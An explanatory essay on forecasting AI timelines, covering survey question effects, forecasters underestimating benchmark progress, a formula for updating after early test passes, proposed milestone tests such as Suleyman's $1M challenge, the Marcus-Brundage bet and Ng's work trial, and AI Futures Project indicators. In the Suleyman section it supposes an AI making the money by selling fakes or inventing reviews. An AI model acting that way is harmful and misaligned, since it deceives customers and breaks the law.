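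In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi suspects that respondents hadn't thought hard about either question. He asks whether they really expect machines that can do everything better than people to go largely unused for generations. His explanation is compatible with the one about question order, because an earlier question can most easily sway people without a settled view.

Some of the gap may come from how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves, using judgement in both steps. A date more than 70 years away may depend heavily on the shape of the curve. But a gap this large has appeared in every round, so the analysis is unlikely to account for most of it.

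AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. It could find out more by asking some people about high-level machine intelligence after the questions about surgeons and truck drivers. If their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved towards 2098, question order would explain much of the gap.

The word "every" also matters, because it makes the date depend on the hardest task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked instead about machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be useless at the rest.

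### How forecasts of tests have fared

Researchers can check forecasts about named tests because many of those tests now have results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

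| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Better language models were behind all four results, so the four mistakes were not independent. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

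Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat either a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A forecaster predicting a test score should therefore probably start from the trend and give a reason for departing from it.

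Forecasters still seem to underestimate progress. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Why an early pass moves the capability date by less

AI may pass a test years earlier than forecast because AI is progressing faster than expected or because the test was easier than it looked. Only faster progress gives much reason to expect other capabilities sooner, so an early pass alone doesn't justify bringing every other AI forecast forward by the same amount.

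Suppose these two sources of error are independent and roughly bell-shaped, with standard deviations of p years for the pace of progress and d years for the test's difficulty. If the test falls x years early, the expected date of the capability should move forward by

x × p² ÷ (p² + d²)

With p at 3 and d at 4, a test passed five years early makes the forecast date for the capability 1.8 years earlier. If AI passes four tests five years early on average, the forecast date becomes about 3.5 years earlier, because errors about the tests' difficulty partly cancel and d² becomes d²/4. This assumes that faster progress brings tests and capabilities forward equally. It also assumes that the four errors are unrelated, which they won't be if one shortcut helps with all the tests.

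In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test results have run far ahead of real work. He compares METR's horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for research. He says the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He attributes the gap to the tests' need for tasks that software can mark, which leaves out the messier parts of a job. If he is right, d is large for these tests, and an early pass should move other dates only a little.

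### Milestones that are harder to game

Several people have proposed using work as the test. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, in which programs must do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do. He proposed measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Developers can't prepare a system for every job as they can for one exam, and forecasters can see progress long before the share reaches 100%.

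However, the share depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. A machine that can replace every cashier covers one occupation out of hundreds, but millions of workers. The law also affects the count. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe drugs, a machine that can do it won't appear in employment statistics, so researchers would have to test it directly. Testing for hundreds of occupations would be very expensive, and employers would change many of the jobs in the meantime.

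Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a much narrower test in 2023. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million within a few months by selling things online. The AI would have to choose a product, deal with manufacturers and run a marketing campaign, and evaluators could check the result on a bank statement.

The test's main weakness is that an AI can pass by luck. A program that starts with $100,000 and places only fair bets until it reaches $1 million or loses everything succeeds 10% of the time, because its average result must equal its starting stake. Ten such programs would produce at least one success 65% of the time. Limiting the AI to retail sales rules out casinos, but whether a product becomes fashionable also depends partly on luck. Requiring three successes in a row would cut the betting program's chance to 0.1%, though the organiser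 would have to risk $300,000.

An AI could also make the money by selling fakes or inventing reviews, so the terms need to exclude illegal profits, and somebody needs to audit the accounts. A person would probably have to open the bank account and sign contracts, which would make it harder to tell how much the AI did alone. If thousands of equally capable systems tried to sell goods at once, competition would keep most of them from multiplying their money tenfold, even though any one of them might have succeeded a year earlier.

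Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, spread the risk over ten tasks. Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, bet in December 2024 that AI would manage fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took the other side. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel
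- write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

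Even if AI does the first six tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four, so a shortcut on one task can't win him the bet. Because nobody may bother to run a test, the terms also give AI credit for a task that was feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, whether or not anyone tried it.

That rule relies heavily on the judges, who have to decide what AI could have done. They can hardly show that a program has no bugs. The two men also had to clarify the terms on obituaries, code and proofs. Under the revised mathematics task, AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers correctly. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time.

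Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late 2026, that Claude and Levent Alpoge have used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If this is true, the judges will have to decide whether a theorem is a "scientific discovery" and whether Alpoge's part in it counts as "little or no human involvement". Zvi also calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing. If AI systems fail both literary tasks, Brundage has to win all the other eight.

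Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not agree on what seven would mean. A reader objected that the hardest tasks demand more than most people could do. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would normally be a fair bet only if Brundage had a 91% chance of winning. These stakes are weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, because each man promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, and the result only decides who picks the charities. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

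In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a test closer to a trial period at work. The candidate gets a computer with a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The candidate doesn't know the job in advance, and an AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

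Keeping the job secret makes preparation difficult, and the candidate gains nothing by pretending to be human. But each trial covers only one job, so an AI that matches skilled people in 30% of such jobs has a 30% chance of passing with a job picked at random. Ng doesn't say how many jobs it has to attempt. A judge who wants AI to fail can also pick a job that suits it badly. More jobs and more judges would help, but each trial needs a skilled professional for several days as a comparison, and a few trials can't distinguish an AI that equals the professional from one that is slightly worse.

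### Forecasts from several indicators

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several methods to estimate when a single milestone will arrive, rather than looking for a better milestone. The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody can run that choice as a test, so the group looks for measurable quantities that should reach some level when the Automated Coder arrives.

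The forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) originally used only METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explain that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they therefore added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until the milestone is then

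T = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and D is the time in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. The bracket is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising U to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thought selection effects had made those figures too low. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier trial found.

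The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Each method has a different weakness. Practice on tasks like those in the test can inflate time horizons, enthusiastic staff can inflate uplift, and a change in prices can alter revenue. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one of these weaknesses produced the date.

Agreement among the three methods is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. If each method's error has a standard deviation of 12 months and the errors are unrelated, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is nearly 11 months. AI Futures uses all three indicators to set one quantity in the same model, the amount of effective computing power that an Automated Coder needs, so a mistake elsewhere in that model would affect all three dates.

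METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, that much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance.

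In response, they tried several new ways to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers than on the best human ones. Trends in research judgement, in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates and in staff reports of uplift gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. They now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

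These new dates also agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information from one company. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's report. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress. A forecaster who used only METR's report or only Naam's data would miss this conflict. With both, it is sensible to widen the range of dates and find out whether the companies really differ or are measuring different things.

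### Writing the forecast down

Whichever milestone forecasters choose, they should fix the conditions before anyone sees a result. For a test, these are the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts, the cost limit and the treatment of cheating, each of which has changed a score enough to reverse a verdict. If the test uses judges, the conditions should also cover how the organisers will select and instruct them. For forecasts spanning several years, a fixed rule is better than an exact prompt, because a prompt written for a 2026 model may work poorly with a 2030 model. The rule could, for example, allow any setting that every customer can use.

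They should also say beforehand what each result would show. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* set out which results would merely generate excitement and which would reveal something new about AI's mathematical ability. Readers could then interpret the medals by a standard set before the results were known.

The capability needs its own forecast, linked to the test by explicit probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will pass Ng's test by 2030. They think AI would then have a 40% chance of being able to do most remote jobs, and a 10% chance if it hasn't passed. Their overall probability for the capability is

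0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31

If an AI passes the test in 2028, that forecaster has already committed to a chance of about 40% that AI can do most remote jobs. Anyone who announces that it can has to explain why they have ruled out the remaining 60% chance that it can't.
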